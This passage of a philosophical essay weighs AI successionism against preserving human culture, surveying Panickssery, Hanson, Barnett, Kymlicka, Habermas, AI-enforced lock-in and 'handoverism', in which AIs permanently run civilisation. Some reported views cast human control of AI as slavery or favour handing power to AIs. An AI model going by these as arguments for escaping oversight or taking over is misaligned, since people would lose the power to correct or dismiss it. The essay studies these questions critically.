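Panickssery concedes that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes AI successionism because she prefers her own kind, a preference she says biology has hardwired in her. She would not sterilise or kill her relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people, and she sees no reason to treat humanity differently. If human extinction were nearly certain, she would favour trying to build a worthy AI successor, but she objects to choosing extinction for the sake of a better successor.

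She does accept very gradual change if each generation endorses the next. Her example is the evolution of humans from chimps (strictly, from an ancestor we share with them). She contrasts this with a case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. The llamas might be as admirable as we are, but they wouldn't be the chimps' descendants.

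Some readers asked whether she should then accept a computer simulating her family and its evolution at enormous speed, with the final generation coming out to repopulate the world. She answered that this might be fine if the simulation had no errors and everyone in it lived a full life. She values her children for themselves, not for the grandchildren they might produce, so the simulation could not skip the generations in between. She was less sure about editing her own genes one at a time until she became her own distant descendant, but thought she might agree if she could reflect on every step.

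On this view, Case B is acceptable if each generation approved of the next, even though our music disappears. This condition is easier to satisfy than Carlsmith's Greek test, because the first generation doesn't have to approve of the last. Case C is not acceptable, because AIs trained on our records are not descendants in Panickssery's sense. Her essay is therefore an argument for human continuity, but it gives almost no support for preserving a particular culture.

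Her family comparison is also less persuasive without the killing and sterilising. Suppose a couple's only son dies in old age without children, and a delightful family moves into the house. We might find it a little sad that the old family has died out, but few people would think the son had a strong duty to prevent it.

A reader also questioned whether it matters that the preference is hardwired. He said he has a biologically hardwired preference for hurting people who vigorously oppose him, and he works hard to keep it in check. Another reader replied that the drive to hurt rivals undermines our other goals, while the preference for humans doesn't have to. The first answered that it can, because a world reserved for humans might contain less happiness and variety than one that also included sentient AIs. Both readers reasonably assumed that a preference, whatever its origin, must hold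 up when weighed against everything else a person cares about.

Partiality also doesn't always favour humans. The same reader said he would want to meet any successors before accepting them, to see whether they gave him the joy he feels when he watches a child play and learn. A commenter on *Alignment and succession* imagines someone who finds a future AI so compassionate and poetic that he leaves it as his descendant instead of having children. If people came to love particular AIs like this, the AIs of Case C would be theirs in a sense that matters, and partiality would give those people a reason to want the AIs to flourish.

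Humanity's endorsement may not protect what Panickssery values either. One reader suggested that most people might, after reflection, come to favour some kind of succession and treat having an unenhanced child as child abuse. The same reader thought it reasonable for Panickssery to worry about this if her values are different. She may be entitled to favour her own kind even if everyone else decides otherwise after careful thought, but she can't then expect to get her way by appealing to what humanity would endorse.

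### Debts to past people

People might owe it to the dead to keep something going, whether or not they are attached to it themselves. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* (2019) that extinction would wrong our forebears who gave up "life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity", because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. They conclude that humanity would do wrong even if it chose extinction unanimously, whereas on some plausible views that choice would be permissible because it would wrong nobody.

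Elizabeth Finneron-Burns replies in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that the idea of realising a sacrifice's benefits is ambiguous. Suppose a woman starves during a siege so that her children can eat. Her sacrifice may have achieved its purpose once they have lived good lives, or it may go on achieving more for as long as she has descendants. Later extinction would take something away from her sacrifice only in the second case.

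Finneron-Burns also thinks the argument assumes, without enough support, that people benefit from coming into existence. Nebel's defence of existing things relies on the view that coming into existence is not better for someone than never existing, so a person who wants to protect human culture probably can't use both arguments.

Kaczmarek and Beard have since explained the obligation as a kind of trust. On their account, someone who makes a sacrifice for another person's good entrusts that person with a duty to get as much value as possible out of it. But this duty is a poor basis for special protection. If a new culture would be better than the one our forebears gave us, the duty seems to favour the new one, just as a man who inherits a failing shop may honour his mother best by selling it.

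What past people would want also depends on what they made their sacrifices for. A soldier who died so that his grandchildren could live in peace would have no complaint about Case B, where his descendants are thriving, but would presumably regret that Case C has no grandchildren in it. A teacher who went to prison for holding lessons in a banned language might object to Case B, and might prefer Case C if the AIs still spoke that language. Some of the dead also sacrificed themselves for causes such as slavery, and we don't owe it to them to continue those causes. So anyone who appeals to the wishes of the dead has to judge which wishes deserve respect, and can't just count sacrifices.

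### Fertile and infertile factions

Hanson accepts that people are partial, but doubts that they should favour humans over AIs. In his Overcoming Bias post "Fertile Factions", he begins by observing that people have long preferred to associate with others like themselves, which makes sense because such associations tend to be more productive. In his conversation with Grace, as Lantz paraphrases it, he said that each person's identity has many dimensions, and that we strongly favour our own side on some of them. Only some of this partiality can be adaptive. Borrowing from Hanson's title, we can call a faction *fertile* if favouring it can increase the share of the future that inherits your features, and *infertile* otherwise.

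Hanson's example of the second kind is a person who opposes letting anyone leave Earth, for fear that settlers will grow rich in space and people on Earth will become a minority. But everyone's genes are on Earth now, so keeping people here confines all of those genes to a small place without making anyone's more common relative to anyone else's. Hanson thinks people make the same mistake when they want all minds to stay within the human range. AIs could spread into a much larger space of possible minds and take our factions with them.

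He used fans of *Star Trek* and *Star Wars* to show how this would work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 600 million people prefer *Star Trek* and 400 million prefer *Star Wars*. If both groups become a hundred times larger by spreading into the new space, the 60 billion *Star Trek* fans will still be 60% of the total. A *Star Trek* fan gains a great deal without losing anything to the other side. But if the 99 billion new minds instead care about neither, *Star Trek* fans will be only 0.6% of the total.

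Grace raised this problem, arguing that on Hanson's own account, minds that spread out will change so much that they won't care about either series. Hanson answered that ChatGPT does care, because people made it care. Grace replied that it can briefly pretend to care. Hanson said its descendants really will care, and will carry on disputes such as Plato against Aristotle as vividly as humans would have. His analogy therefore depends on AIs inheriting our attachments, and evidence that language models can reproduce people's opinions doesn't show that AIs will inherit them.

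Whether a faction is fertile also depends on what counts as a gene. If only DNA counts, favouring humans over AIs is fertile, because a world of AIs would contain none of our DNA. Hanson can call it infertile because he also counts cultural features and expects AIs to inherit them. Someone who rejects his broad sense of "descendant" has no reason to agree that favouring humans over AIs is infertile.

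The fact that a preference is maladaptive is not by itself a reason to abandon it. A man could spread his genes by donating to every sperm bank that accepts him, but that doesn't give him a reason to do so. Similarly, the person who opposed leaving Earth might simply love Earth and not care how common his genes are. Some of the worst kinds of partiality are adaptive. A tribe that drove its neighbours off good land and raised its own children there would have many descendants.

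Adaptiveness matters to people who want part of their culture to last. If the people who love fado have few children and refuse to teach it to outsiders, they have a reason to change those habits, but not to stop loving fado.

Explaining where a preference came from can also discredit either side. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a similar explanation of the wish to be replaced. He argues that people who build AI want to believe that they are on the right side of history and that the future will be good, which is hard to reconcile with believing that AI may be catastrophic. Successionism is one way to ease this tension, and it can draw on existing ideas that emphasise the bad side of human life and make our replacement seem less tragic. If Kulveit is right, we should be suspicious when an AI developer finds successionism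 attractive, but we still have to examine the arguments for it.

### Barnett's charge and the comparison with racism

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of an AI company, argues in *The standard case for delaying AI* that many effective altruists rely on partiality to humans without admitting it. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and they often defend delaying AI on utilitarian grounds. They argue that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while faster progress would only bring that value a little sooner, so even a tiny reduction in the risk justifies a long delay. Since they think delaying AI would reduce the risk, they conclude that we should delay it.

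Barnett thinks this argument works for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave no civilisation, whereas AIs that took over could build one across many galaxies. To favour delay, a utilitarian who gives equal weight to all sentient beings would therefore need evidence that the AIs' civilisation would be worse than ours. Barnett has seen little such evidence and suspects that most supporters of delay are relying on a preference for the human species as a category. He doesn't deny that there could be a utilitarian argument for delay, for example one showing that AIs would not be conscious.

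He agrees that extinction would be terrible for the people alive at the time. But he thinks their interests favour speed unless the risk is high, because advanced AI might cure diseases that would otherwise kill them. In one exchange, he supposes that a ten-year pause would cut the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die in that time. His argument assumes that AI could have saved all of them, including those who died in the first month. His critic also expected a pause to reduce the risk by more than one percentage point per year.

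Barnett says he cares more about his family, his friends and other living people than about strangers who don't exist yet. But he objects to partiality towards an abstract category, which he compares to a nationalist putting the nation's survival above the welfare of its people. He also suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments, to see whether they still sound reasonable.

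If Barnett is right that we may be partial only to individuals, partiality can't justify protecting a culture. But people love things that aren't individuals. A man can love the Welsh language without loving every Welsh speaker, and there is nothing wrong with that as long as he doesn't sacrifice the speakers to the language. Similarly, it isn't objectionable for a North American to want jazz to last, unless he also wants other people's music to disappear or wants to stop them from making it.

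In *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett argues that future AIs are quite likely to matter morally, and that it is arbitrary to treat a mind differently because it runs on silicon rather than carbon. Singer and others similarly compare speciesism to racism. Williams replied that people treat "it's a human being" as a reason to help without further justification, whereas racists usually feel they have to justify themselves with a claim about what the other race is like. But a racist who offered no justification would still be a racist, so this can't be the whole difference between racism and favouring humans.

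Carlsmith points out that any ethics requires drawing lines somewhere and justifying them. One of Barnett's readers objected similarly, asking why he didn't value rocks or plants. Barnett answered that utilitarians since Jeremy Bentham have treated sentience or preferences as morally relevant and species as irrelevant, but he accepted that utilitarianism is also arbitrary from a sufficiently neutral point of view. So to dismiss partiality to humans, he has to explain what is wrong with drawing a line there, and not just object that it draws one.

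Racism is wrong largely because it denies people the concern and rights they are owed. Partiality doesn't have to do this. A father may pay for his daughter's lessons, but he may not bribe the judges of her competition or break another competitor's fingers. If AIs can suffer, people who favoured human culture by ignoring that suffering would be open to the comparison with racism, but people who only spent their own evenings singing human songs would not.

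Another reader defended preferring future humans because our shared genes and culture make their values more likely than an AI's to resemble ours. Barnett replied that future AIs will not have random values, because people will train them on human data. They disagree about which successors would care about the things we care about. That question wouldn't matter to someone who favoured humans regardless of what those humans valued. The people of Case B share our genes but have dropped our music, so a supporter of delay who would welcome Case B and regret Case C is protecting the species rather than its culture.

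### Why people who oppose extinction disagree

Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, separates two things that could be bad about the end of humanity. *Going Extinct* is the process by which people disappear, and *Being Extinct* is the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that a process involving suffering or early death would be bad, but this leaves three positions on what comes after:

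- *Equivalence views* hold that extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad.
- *Further-loss views* hold that the absence of humanity is an additional loss.
- *Pro-extinctionist views* hold that the absence would be better than our continued existence, though most of their supporters reject killing as a way to bring it about.

Torres, who leans towards the equivalence view, would still want to prevent an extinction catastrophe because of the enormous suffering and death it would cause. But if people freely stopped having children and nobody suffered as a result, then on the equivalence view nothing about the outcome would be bad. This scenario is close to Case C. The last generations might suffer, though. Torres notes that people who know humanity is ending can no longer comfort one another by saying "It's not the end of the world", and may feel despair that an ordinary disaster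 wouldn't cause. AIs that kept the songs going might comfort some of them.

People who hold further-loss views give several reasons why our absence would be bad: the loss of the happiness that future people would have had, unfinished projects such as a complete theory of the universe, the loss of the only known beings who can act for moral reasons, and the end of art, jokes and friendship. Some add that nobody would remember the dead. Torres traces the concern for art to Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which the sole survivor of a plague lists the poetry, music, philosophy and laughter lost with humanity.

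AIs might prevent many of these losses. In Case C they could finish the science and remember the dead, and if they were conscious they could also be happy, make moral choices and enjoy the songs. Someone who opposes extinction only because of these losses might therefore accept Case C, but someone who opposes it out of partiality to human beings would not, however well the AIs did.

People who agree that we should avoid human extinction may also mean different things by "human". Torres quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which would include AIs, and a definition by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill that includes non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. Someone who accepts such a definition could work to replace *Homo sapiens*, which could horrify someone who uses "human" only for our species. In Case C, they would disagree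 about whether humanity had gone extinct.

### What people say they want

Barnett doubts that most people care very much about the species. He imagines a choice between two futures. In the first, everyone alive gets 100 more years in a utopia and then dies painlessly, and sentient aliens settle the world. In the second, everyone suffers for two years and dies painfully, and different humans take over. He suspects that most people would choose the first.

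He is probably right, but the choice shows only that people don't put the species above everything else, since favouring it would mean giving up a century in utopia. To test whether they care about the species at all, we would have to offer them the same 100 years in both futures and ask whether humans or aliens should come next.

Two readers of Panickssery's essay also disagreed about public opinion, though neither cited a survey. One guessed that no outcome would be desirable to more than half the population, and the other thought it highly likely that most people don't want AIs to replace humanity.

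In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked 2,507 participants in Britain and the United States to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80% of people, and one that killed everyone. Most participants didn't think that the difference between the last two outcomes was the greatest. The share who did was higher when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, or when participants were told that survivors would go on to build a very good future. This suggests that the deaths had distracted many participants from the loss of future generations. But the study didn't include AI successors, so it can't show whether people would think such successors made up for that loss.

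Polls about AI more often ask about safety. In a 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is provably safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. A person could give either answer because they fear dying, and still not object to a peaceful succession.

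A better survey would describe Cases B and C, state that nobody suffers in either, and ask people which they would regret more. The answers would help us judge reasons of partiality, which depend on what people are attached to, but they couldn't show whether human music is better than what replaces it. If most people regretted Case C and didn't mind Case B, that would show they are more attached to humans than to present human culture. A minority who loved the music would still have their own reason to keep it, just as the father has a reason to pay for lessons that nobody else in town would buy.

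## What protection would involve and what it would cost later generations

A woman who wants fado to outlast her could record the singers, pay for lessons for any child who wants them, or try to delay whatever is displacing the music until people have had time to compare the two. She could also try to make her descendants sing it. All of these would protect fado, but some would burden other people much more than others.

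### Four strengths of protection

*Records*, such as scores and films, keep information about a practice. *Support* helps people who already want to continue it. *Delay* gives people time to judge a change before it becomes hard to reverse. *Binding* makes successors keep the practice whatever they would otherwise have wanted, by law or by shaping their minds so that they never want to stop.

| | What it preserves | Who bears the burden | What could justify it |
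|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Knowledge of the practice and a chance to revive it | Whoever pays for the archive | Almost any interest in the practice, even curiosity |
| Support | The practice, while enough people want it | Taxpayers or donors who could have bought something else | Partiality, fairness to a minority, or Cohen's bias towards existing things |
| Delay | Time to compare the old practice with the new one | People who would gain from the new one | Objections to value drift, or doubt about what people would lose |
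| Binding | The practice, whatever anyone comes to think of it | Successors who had no say | A reason strong enough to outweigh the successors' own wishes |

Someone who accepts the no-special-value claim can still want good records, because records give later people an option they are free to ignore. Records can also make revival possible. Hebrew came back into everyday speech partly because people had gone on reading it, whereas nobody can revive the music of ancient Greece in the same way. But records don't keep a practice in use, and most people who love a song want people to keep singing it.

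Support for a culture works only as long as somebody wants to continue it. In Case A, where the grandchildren freely take up their neighbours' language, a government could offer free classes in the old one, but the old language would still disappear if nobody came. Partiality towards one's own culture is enough to justify spending one's own money on the classes, but spending taxes requires a reason that other taxpayers could accept.

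Some Amish communities let a few members try a new device and watch how it affects family and church life before deciding whether to allow it. People need time to reflect before they can give a change their considered approval, so delay can make sense even to those who don't think the old ways are better. Waiting a generation for a new style of music would harm hardly anyone, but waiting that long for a medicine would kill people. A group that delays alone may also fall behind its rivals, which is why Bostrom thought only a single world order could control such changes for long.

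Binding later generations is much harder to justify, partly because every generation could claim the same right to do it. Suppose each generation required all later ones to spend one hour of the school week on one of its arts. With a 30-hour week and 25 years to a generation, the timetable would be full after 750 years, and the next children would have no school time for any art of their own. Those children have no reason to prefer our arts just because we love them. Cohen's principle would give them a reason, but it is uncertain how much weight that reason should have.

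### What states have agreed to do

The main international agreement on protecting living practices, as opposed to buildings and objects, is the *Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage* (2003) of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. It covers practices, expressions, knowledge and skills that communities, groups or, in some cases, individuals recognise as part of their heritage. It describes this heritage as something that communities constantly recreate, so a storyteller who invents new stories isn't damaging it. It excludes customs that conflict with human rights, such as castrating boys to preserve their voices.

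The treaty defines *safeguarding* as measures to keep a practice viable. These include recording the practice through documentation and research, and supporting it through teaching, promotion and revival. Nothing in the definition requires anyone to take part in a practice or stops a community from abandoning one.

UNESCO's 2003 convention on intangible cultural heritage requires states to take the "necessary measures" to safeguard the heritage in their territory, identify it with the participation of communities, and keep inventories of it up to date. But it doesn't specify which measures are necessary, and states only have to "endeavour" to do most of what would keep a practice alive, such as supporting training, teaching young people about it, and involving the people who maintain it. A government could therefore meet its most definite duty, keeping an inventory, by listing a dance that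 nobody under sixty can perform, without helping anyone younger learn it. UNESCO also keeps a list of heritage in urgent need of safeguarding, and states can apply for experts, training or money to help safeguard their heritage.

The treaty's member states recognise that safeguarding heritage is of general interest to humanity, which suggests that outsiders have a reason to care about fado too. But under the treaty, a practice counts as heritage only if somebody regards it as theirs. If the grandchildren in Case A stopped thinking of their grandparents' stories as their own, and nobody else adopted the stories, the treaty would no longer apply to them.

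### Whether a state may aim at a culture's survival

The Canadian province of Quebec has gone well beyond records and support. Its laws prevent French speakers and immigrants from sending their children to English-language schools, though English-speaking Canadians may, and require businesses with more than fifty employees to operate in French. The province also banned commercial signs in any other language. Canada's Supreme Court struck down that ban but accepted that Quebec could require French alongside other languages. Quebec then used a constitutional clause to override the judgment for a limited period.

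In *Multiculturalism*, Taylor, Appiah and colleagues (1994) debate whether a liberal state may aim at a culture's survival. Many liberals think that a state should not favour any view of the good life, because doing so would treat citizens who hold other views as less than equal. A neutral state might still keep French available to anyone who wants it, much as it keeps the air clean. Charles Taylor, a philosopher from Quebec, replies that Quebecers also want there to be people in future who will want to speak French, and that their policies "actively seek to create members of the community".

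Taylor thinks a society can pursue this goal and still be liberal if it respects people who don't share the goal and protects fundamental rights, such as free speech and the free practice of religion. He considers the choice of language for a shop sign an important privilege rather than a fundamental right, and thinks a government may restrict it for a strong enough reason.

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argues that states protect cultures for the sake of their members, whose identities depend on them. A culture normally lasts because it convinces the people who grow up in it that it is worth continuing. A state can make this possible, but guaranteeing it would take away the members' "freedom to say yes or no", which they need to make their heritage their own. Habermas therefore denies that a state can conserve cultures as it conserves endangered species. Unlike animals, people can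 have opinions about whether their way of life should continue, as Quebecers may about French. He adds that cultures stay alive by responding to criticism and borrowing from strangers, even to the point of breaking with their own traditions.

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that Quebecers want their own descendants to carry on the culture. Paying unrelated people to speak Quebec French on a South Pacific island would not satisfy them. He thinks this wish can therefore conflict with the descendants' autonomy, just as parents who insist on an arranged marriage can override a daughter's wishes. In his view, Quebec goes too far when it requires French-speaking families to educate their children in French. But he accepts that children don't begin with values of their own, so adults have to give them some.

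Appiah's island resembles Case C, where AIs carry on human music after humans have dwindled away. If he is right about what Quebecers want, AIs that spoke perfect Quebec French would satisfy them only if they saw the AIs as their descendants, which is how Hanson sees AIs.

Quebec's school law falls between support and binding. It restricts families, but a public school has to teach in some language, and a pupil who leaves a French school can still learn English, move to Toronto or vote to repeal the law. Habermas's objection would apply fully only if the pupil could do none of these things. The law also seems to have worked. In the early 1970s most children of immigrants in Quebec went to English-language schools, while in recent years about nine in ten have gone to French ones. A government can evidently greatly improve a language's prospects without guaranteeing its survival, though parents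 who wanted an English education for their children have had to give it up.

In *Cultural Success*, Patten distinguishes a right to have one's culture succeed from a right to fair conditions for pursuing its success. Suppose a government gives speakers of a small language their own television channel, but everyone watches something else. The speakers have had a fair chance in this respect, though their language may still decline. Habermas can accept a right to fair conditions because it leaves people free to choose something other than their own culture.

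### Whether people need a culture of their own

Kymlicka gives a liberal reason for protecting minority cultures, which doesn't depend on the cultures mattering for their own sake. His argument, from *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), goes roughly like this:

1. People need to be able to choose their way of life and change their minds about it.
2. To choose, they need options that mean something to them.
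3. Options get their meaning from a shared language and history.
4. Most people find it very hard to move from their own culture into another.
5. So people whose culture is insecure lack something that members of the majority take for granted, and a fair state should help to secure it.

In *The Canadian School of Thought*, Tremblay quotes Kymlicka's definition of a culture as "an intergenerational community, more or less institutionally complete", with its own territory, language and history. Kymlicka wants to secure the existence of such a community while leaving its members free to change its character.

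Kymlicka's argument supports the grandparents in Case A more than their language. The grandparents need newspapers and neighbours they can understand, but their grandchildren have a full set of options in the other language. The people of Case B, who have dropped all our music, also have a rich culture to choose from. The argument would therefore allow both the language and the music to disappear once nobody needed them in order to choose.

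The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron doubts that people need a single culture. In *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative*, he takes his picture of the modern self from the novelist Salman Rushdie, who celebrated mixture and impurity. Waldron imagines someone of Irish ancestry who lives in San Francisco, learns Spanish, eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi on Japanese equipment and practises Buddhist meditation. This person has plenty of meaningful options, drawn from many places. So even if choice requires cultural material, it doesn't follow that the material must come from one intact culture. He also warns that communities "do not come ready-packaged", and that loyalty to them can include old hatreds of their neighbours.

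Kymlicka answers that Waldron's San Franciscan belongs to one culture, that of English-speaking America, which offers its members food and music from all over the world. This is a good reply, since the man probably votes and works in English. But it also shows that Kymlicka's argument gives little reason to protect particular features of a culture. If a culture can take in Verdi and Buddhist meditation and still provide the same context for choice, it could presumably do so without jazz.

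Waldron also objects to preservation itself. He argues that cultures grow, merge and sometimes wither, so preserving one means picking a favourite moment in its history and holding it there, which may cripple its ability to adapt. In *Tribalism and the Myth of the Framework*, he draws on the philosopher Karl Popper to argue that attempts to revive tribal custom are futile and inauthentic once people know other societies well enough to criticise their own. The revival of Hebrew suggests this is too pessimistic, at least about languages. The people who revived it knew several other languages, and they added words for things that no ancient speaker had seen.

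### Power over later generations

Quebec's pupils can vote against its school law when they grow up, but C. S. Lewis, the literary scholar who wrote the Narnia stories, worried about people who would never get the chance to reject what earlier generations had chosen for them. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he argued that what we call humanity's power over nature is really a power that some people have over others, such as an airline's power to refuse to carry someone. Likewise, people who decide who will be born, and with what character, have power over everyone who comes later.

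Each generation normally limits its predecessors' power over it by rebelling. Lewis imagined a generation that had mastered eugenics and psychological conditioning so completely that its successors could not rebel. Those successors might own wonderful machines, but they would be weaker than their ancestors, who had already decided how their descendants would use the machines. Only a few planners within the dominant generation, whom Lewis called the Conditioners, would make the decisions.

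Lewis didn't object to teaching children values. He compared traditional teachers to grown birds that teach young ones to fly, and the Conditioners to poultry keepers, who shape birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. He thought the traditional teacher obeyed the same moral law he passed on, whereas the Conditioners would decide what conscience other people should have, guided only by their own impulses.

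This contrast is harder to apply to the arts. People who believe in an objective moral law rarely think it requires anyone to love a particular art, such as fado. Someone who made all future people love fado would be imposing a taste, even if she sincerely loved it herself. Lewis's argument is therefore stronger against fixing an art forever than against making a ban on torture permanent, although a mistake about morals could do far more harm.

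Hanson reaches a similar conclusion about AIs for different reasons. He writes in Quillette that we must free our artificial descendants to "choose what they will become". In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that people do little to control their human descendants' culture beyond teaching them when young, and that each generation of adults is free to change it. Yet many people want to make digital minds serve humans and to stop their cultures from moving away from ours. To him, this "looks a lot like slavery".

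Hanson is motivated partly by wanting competition among digital minds to end the cultural drift he fears. This is in tension with his appeal to freedom, because a mind that can't afford an unprofitable hobby isn't very free to choose what it becomes. Nobody would be in control of Hanson's world, neither Lewis's Conditioners nor the minds living in it.

As Carlsmith argued with his boulder case, choosing who will exist is not brainwashing anyone. A developer who gives a new AI a love of music isn't overriding anything it wanted before. But some choices about whom to create may still be wrong. A reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* imagined a being who wanted nothing more than to clean houses for almost no pay. He thought it might be cruel to stop it from cleaning once it existed, but he was much less sure that anyone should knowingly create it.

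### Designing AIs to love our culture

Parents shape their children before the children can object. A couple who sing to their daughter every night are partly responsible for her tastes, and most people think this is fine. Someone who wants AIs to inherit our music might say that training them to love it is no different.

Habermas gave a reason to disagree in *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), his book about genetic engineering. He thought that a teenager can reject parts of her upbringing and make the rest her own, but can't do the same with genes her parents chose before she was born. He feared that people designed this way might not see their lives as fully their own, or see themselves as the equals of those who designed them.

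The comparison is imperfect, because an ordinary child has no say in her genes either. But nobody chose those genes to suit a purpose, and her temperament may frustrate her parents' plans. An AI may have no temperament apart from what its developers and their data give it. Developers can also copy a finished system, so one company's taste in music could become the taste of millions of minds, whereas parents raise only a few children.

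Leaving AIs alone would not avoid the problem. Appiah's point about children applies to AIs too, since an AI doesn't start with values of its own that its developers could respect. Even if nobody tries to give it a love of music, commercial pressure and the accidents of training will give it some tendencies. The choice is therefore mostly about which tendencies to encourage and how firmly to fix them.

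Nobody yet knows how to give an AI a reliable taste for anything, but suppose developers could build three kinds. The first would know all our songs but have no interest in them, like an archive. The second would start out loving them but might later tire of them, as people do. Building it would be much like raising a child in a culture. The third could never stop loving them, whatever it learned or heard.

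The third AI's singing could have worth even if the AI couldn't do otherwise. Most parents couldn't stop loving their children if they tried, and nobody thinks less of their love for that reason. But a permanent need to sing would make the AI suffer if it one day lived among minds that found its songs unbearable, and its designers would have given it that need for their own satisfaction. The design also might not save the songs unless its designers could hold back competing AIs that had no need to sing.

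### Lock-in and competition

Some people want to bind successors more broadly. Erik Hoel, in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, treats it as an axiom that the future must remain recognisably human. He argues that the further civilisations move from ordinary humans, the less certain our judgements about them become, until our ethics no longer applies. He asks, for example, what the murder of an individual would mean to a single mind the size of a planet. This is a good reason to go slowly but a weaker reason to bind successors, because our inability to judge a strange future doesn't show that it is bad.

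The philosopher William MacAskill argues against lock-in, the permanent fixing of values, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). A society that had fixed its values a few centuries ago might well have made slavery permanent, and we have little reason to think we are the first people to make no serious moral mistakes. He compares the present to molten glass, which people can shape until it sets.

Earlier attempts to make a way of life permanent failed partly because rulers died and their heirs wanted different things. AI could remove that obstacle. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that a powerful regime could store a detailed description of its values, use error correction to keep it from changing, and have AIs enforce those values for millions of years or longer.

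MacAskill recognises that preventing lock-in may require locking in a few institutions to keep other things open. Germany's constitution does something similar by forbidding amendments that would undermine human dignity or the basic principles of democracy. This restricts later Germans but leaves them free to make cultural choices, such as what to sing.

Even if no generation binds its successors, later generations may not get to choose their future. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, observes on the Effective Altruism Forum that nobody decided that farming should replace foraging, or that states and slavery should spread. He thinks that while competition or random drift remains strong, "no generation ever really gets to choose the future". Strong coordination followed by lock-in might give one generation a rare chance to choose. Missing that chance would be bad only if that generation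 would have chosen something better than what happened by default.

Garfinkel also suspects that technology and economic change have transformed societies more than drifting values have. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC. If so, keeping people's values the same might not preserve their practices. A village could still love its shanties but no longer have ropes to haul while singing them. But some differences last for centuries without anyone enforcing them. A reader pointed out that vegetarianism has long been much more common in India than in China, and Garfinkel agreed that such variation can matter and persist.

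Competition can close off options as thoroughly as a regime can. If copied workers with no interest in music displace all the others, their descendants are no freer to take it up than people under a permanent ban. The remedies for these two problems are in tension, because people need shared rules to restrain competition but must be able to change those rules to prevent lock-in.

Rules that expire might protect human culture without binding later generations. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, about the time in which half the adults then alive would have died. A music subsidy with the same time limit could protect musicians from competitors while leaving each generation free to end it. The subsidy would last only if people still wanted music, and if one generation let it lapse, there might be nobody left to teach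 music to the next.

### Comfort without control

An AI government might keep every feature of present culture and still leave people with no say in what happened to it. In her November 2026 essay *Handing over humanity*, Teslo describes meeting people in San Francisco's AI industry who regard something like this as one of the better outcomes. One, who works at a large AI company, told her he saw no alternative to permanent rule by AI, and that it was still much better than everyone dying.

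Teslo calls the hopeful version of this view "handoverism", in which humans survive in comfort but AIs decide where human civilisation goes. She cites a recent essay by Scott Alexander, which she reads as favouring a world that a fully aligned AI arranges as it sees fit. She doubts that anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough for this. She also asks what democracy would mean in such a world, at what point most of humanity would have consented to the handover, and how people without work would remain useful to one another.

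Teslo's evidence about the industry comes mostly from conversations during her first three weeks in the city, and she admits that building a technology doesn't make someone good at predicting its effects. Garfinkel's point about farming also applies, since humanity can't lose collective control over its future if it never had any. But he separates this from the worry that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. Teslo's complaint is strongest when it is about this second worry. People can have that kind of influence without controlling the course of history, as medieval peasants did when they chose which songs to teach their children.

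On Patten's account, a culture's survival depends on that sort of control. If AIs ran the schools and chose what every child heard, human culture could end even though children still sang all the old songs.

People could let an AI run things but keep the power to dismiss it, as shareholders can dismiss a company's manager. They could then use that power if their children found life under the AI boring. If they gave up that power, they would also be deciding for their grandchildren, who might have preferred to make their own decisions, even bad ones.
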